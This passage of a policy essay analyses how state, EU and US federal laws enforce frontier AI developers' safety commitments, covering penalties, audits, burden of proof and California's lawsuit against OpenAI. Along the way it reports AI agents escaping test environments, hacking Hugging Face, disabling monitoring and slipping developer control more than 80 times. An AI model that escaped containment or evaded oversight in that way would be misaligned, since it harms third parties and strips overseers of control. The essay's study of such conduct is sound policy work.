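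In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI explained that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had therefore already conceded part of the trigger. A developer that acts on suspicion can make a later case against itself easier to prove.

OpenAI's reply depended on the model's limited ability to work alone for long periods. The company had judged this ability from proxy tests and expert opinion, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to prove this, because the burden of proof is on the state.

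The missing response would have been simpler to establish. OpenAI's defense was that it did not need the safeguards, not that it had them.

A case about procedure might have been even simpler. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and gave its own reading in the safety report that came with the model. If that reading was a material change to the framework, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the changed framework and a justification. A judge could decide this by comparing documents, without knowing what the model can do. But OpenAI could answer that it had only clarified what the framework already meant.

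The company also said that it was "confident in our compliance". That statement might be false if its reading was wrong, but SB 53 exempts statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. Vague wording therefore protects a developer by making a breach harder to show and a mistaken claim of compliance easier to excuse. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

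### What California requires

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) imposes its full set of duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use.

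SB 53 lets a company set its own thresholds and change them if it publishes its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with public goals in February 2026. So a company can still weaken its framework if it does so openly, although the law can stop it from quietly ignoring the framework.

The rule on statements covers misleading claims as well as false ones. In August, Anthropic claimed that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2, when its own figures implied 1.97. The claim was literally true but might still count as misleading. Anthropic would have a good defense, though, since METR's researchers also mostly leaned towards "not crossed".

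Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot see these summaries. Officials get some information from them about models that have no public users, but SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect those models. A company that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

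Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior.

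The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore not have been reportable, but a lawyer could argue either side. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were in a test, although the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception.

SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it a monthly update. SB 53's protections cover only staff whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents, although other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the wiki.

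Late amendments to the bill introduced several of these limits. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The last change matters because contractors can see failures that employees miss, such as the lack of filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

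Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. That seems right to me, since the law currently relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

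### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, including the duty to comply with a framework and the good-faith exemption.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the framework and audits start in January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
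| Outside audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | Not required | Required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $3 million |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. A detailed promise is easier to enforce, but requiring detail also gives a company a reason to promise less. New York's financial regulator will have a dedicated office funded by the developers. Unlike SB 53, the New York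 act has no section on whistleblowers.

The start of the reporting period may matter more than its length. California's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period can also begin when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable under such a rule, New York could have argued that the period began before July 20, when OpenAI found that its agents were linked to the attack.

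Illinois went furthest on verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed the state's law on July 7, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's whistleblower duties start a year before the audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the act. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of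 the report.

This kind of auditor can establish that a filter was off or that the company skipped a test. But it checks only compliance with the framework, so a dangerous model that passes every required test could still get a clean audit.

### The EU can test the models itself

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Next Web reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

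The power to evaluate models matters most for the trigger. The American states mostly have to rely on tests that the company or its auditor ran, whereas the Commission can run its own. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to request safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which takes much less evidence than proving that a model has crossed a threshold. This lower standard suits capabilities such as biological weapons, where even the developers are unsure after years of testing.

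Under Article 101, withholding a document, supplying misleading information or denying access to a model is a separate offense with the same maximum fine as the breach itself. A developer that hides evidence of a breach therefore risks a fine even if the Commission can't prove the breach.

Martino Lena objects that the Commission still depends on the companies' own definitions. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, for instance, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a much safer-looking score. Martino Lena proposes a public list of where developers make such choices, so that officials can compare the choices. The list would make it harder to disguise a judgment as a technical necessity, though the Commission could not use it to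 determine which judgment was right.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models, so the duty at issue seems to be managing risk during development. The main evidence so far comes from the companies. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could lose even with full proof of what happened, because the act would not cover this kind of testing.

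### Federal review with secret criteria

The US federal government has taken almost the opposite approach. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a system for companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that participation is voluntary and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret.

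Here the government knows the criteria for review and the developer has to guess them, whereas in most commitments only the developer can see the trigger. De Mooy accepts that some test methods should be classified but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review. Export controls have long worked this way, publishing limits on things like encryption strength but keeping the methods of assessment secret. De Mooy also thinks a model should go ahead when the time for review runs out, unless the government names a legal reason to stop it.

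Classifying a threshold keeps companies from tuning a model to fall just below it. But companies also can't prepare safeguards for a trigger they don't know about, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

A voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors followed in September 2026. Such an accord has no fine of its own, but a company that falsely said it was following one could still break a state law against misleading statements.

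The government showed in June that it can also act without a company's consent. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic said the government had used export-control powers to order the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models.

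The duty at issue was compliance with export controls, not Anthropic's own safety policy. De Mooy notes that the government had published no criteria and no path for reinstating the models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had strong evidence of danger, weak evidence, or a different reason.

The nineteen-day suspension came within days of launch. A company that earned all its revenue from the suspended models would lose about 5% of its annual revenue, more than the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. An emergency power like this is useful when a model may be about to cause serious harm, but it is a poor way to enforce a written commitment because a company that doesn't know what it did wrong can't learn to comply.

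### California against OpenAI

State attorneys general responded more slowly to the Hugging Face break-in. In August several of them warned OpenAI that they would take "decisive action". Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) relied on public reporting for its account of the incident. California followed with a subpoena. Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued OpenAI on November 16, 118 days after the company disclosed the attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

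Bonta did not have to prove that any model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit claims OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting agents enter other people's systems. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a large number of people.

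Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also uses OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains how this evidence supports the claim about OpenAI's statements. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested under strict controls with constant oversight, while its staff allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

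That comparison seems the strongest part of the case, because the state can check the assurance against OpenAI's own timeline. The nuisance claim looks harder, because the court must weigh the risk to the public against the value of the testing, and companies have to test dangerous abilities somehow.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. It has a point about incentives, since a company that never searched its records would have given Bonta far less to use. But *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" from Bonta's office. The office says it therefore doesn't know the full extent of the problem.

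Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The testing order would probably matter most. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $200,000 for each defendant, but they could be far larger if it counted every person misled by a false statement.

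### Telling investors

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

A safety framework puts pressure on a company to find that it has not crossed a line. A share offering creates the opposite pressure, because investors can sue if the company plays down a risk. This helps explain why Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold.

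Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models, and expectations are hard to prove false. But in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A court could therefore examine the forecasts that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

Investors' claims can also be much larger than a safety fine. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and a misleading statement accounted for a 5% fall in their value, investors could claim about $500 million.

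However, securities law protects investors, not the people a model might harm. If a secret shortcut never affects the share price, investors have nothing to sue over. SB 53, by contrast, does not count a fall in share value as damage. A company may also protect itself by listing every possible danger, which makes it hard for readers to tell which ones are real.

### Are the penalties large enough?

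By the earlier compliance inequality, the penalty times the chance of paying it must be at least what the developer saves by breaching. Suppose a training run costs $100 million in computing, and the developer saves $20 million by skipping monitoring that would add 20%, roughly what OpenAI says its new system costs. If the state audits half the time and those audits detect 70% of breaches, the developer has a 35% chance of paying, so the penalty must be at least about $57 million.

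The table compares this with the maximum penalties. It assumes that an enforcer who detects the breach can prove every violation, and that the company has $20 billion in annual turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost of one violation | Violations needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $350,000 | 58 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million each | $350,000 for the first | 20 |
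| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per defendant | $875 | About 22,900 |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $210 million | 1 |

A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter a breach that saves $20 million, even if detection were certain. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would have required six violations.

The way a court counts violations may matter more than the maximum fine. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If each day without monitoring counts separately, 58 days would be enough, and a training run can easily last longer. If the whole run counts once, the fine is a minor business expense. A legislature could settle this by making the penalty daily or tying it to revenue.

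The calculation leaves out lost customers, court orders and the embarrassment of being caught, all of which could hurt a frontier developer more than the fine. It also assumes that the state audits half the time, which is a high estimate, since neither California nor New York requires any audits.

### Moving the burden of proof

Penalties don't help if the state can't prove its case. One remedy is to make the developer prove that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are in place. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had trouble proving that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long periods.

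Under SB 53, if an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to a punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must give "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The company bears this burden because it holds the records and knows its own motives. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, since a developer can show that a filter was running far more easily than an outsider can show that it wasn't.

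It applies less well to capabilities, where the developer may not know the answer either. Fining every company that can't prove its model lacks a capability would punish honest uncertainty, and it might fall hardest on small developers that can't afford a long trial with people. I would therefore put the burden on the developer to show that it carried out its procedures and safeguards. When the capability is in doubt, the developer should have to apply the safeguard and be fined only if it then fails to do so.

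### Inspectors and auditors

Another remedy is to put officials inside the companies. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed this for EU safety teams, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Unlike the voluntary evaluators that Amodei wants to invite, an inspector with legal powers could stay after giving the company bad news, and could notice a skipped test the same day.

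The main objections to resident inspectors concern trust and skill. Inspectors would see valuable secrets, and a company could reasonably fear leaks to competitors or intelligence agencies. Governments would also have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and some inspectors might hope to work there later. These problems seem manageable for a handful of developers if inspectors rotate and cannot join the company for a few years afterwards. It would be harder to guard against a government that uses its access for political purposes.

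Licensed auditors would spread auditing work among private organizations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (Transparency Coalition, October 2026) described California's plans for audit standards and a state registry. The registry law forbids anyone not on the registry to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. The Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws, compares the new auditors to accounting firms, whose business depends on their reputation. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

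That example also counts against the proposal, because the fear of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors from its registry.

The technology industry group NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois audits because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for them. The criticism is fair for questions such as whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker. It is much weaker for whether the company ran a promised test or kept its filters on, because an auditor can check these from records. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to let the auditing profession grow, according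 to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Audits could begin sooner if they started with these procedural checks.

### Making concealment cost more than the breach

A developer that discovers its own breach can expect to pay less by hiding it than by reporting it if the chance of exposure is low enough. Suppose that reporting leads to a certain $1 million penalty, while a hidden breach has a 30% chance of becoming public. If it does, the developer pays $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for failing to report it. Hiding the breach then has an expected cost of $600,000, compared with $1 million for reporting it.

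The total penalty for a hidden breach would have to exceed $3.3 million to make reporting cheaper. A discount for companies that come forward would have a similar effect. If the penalty for a reported breach were $200,000, the present $2 million penalty for a hidden one would be enough. The discount doesn't depend on a court's willingness to impose a huge fine, but the public may object when a company pays very little for a serious failure.

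Heavy penalties for concealment can also discourage companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records. A company that never did so would have nothing to report, and a deadline that runs from discovery would never start. Staff might also avoid writing down their suspicions. Companies that have a duty to report should therefore also be required to keep logs that agents can't alter and to search them on a fixed schedule. Failing to search would then itself be a breach that an auditor can prove.
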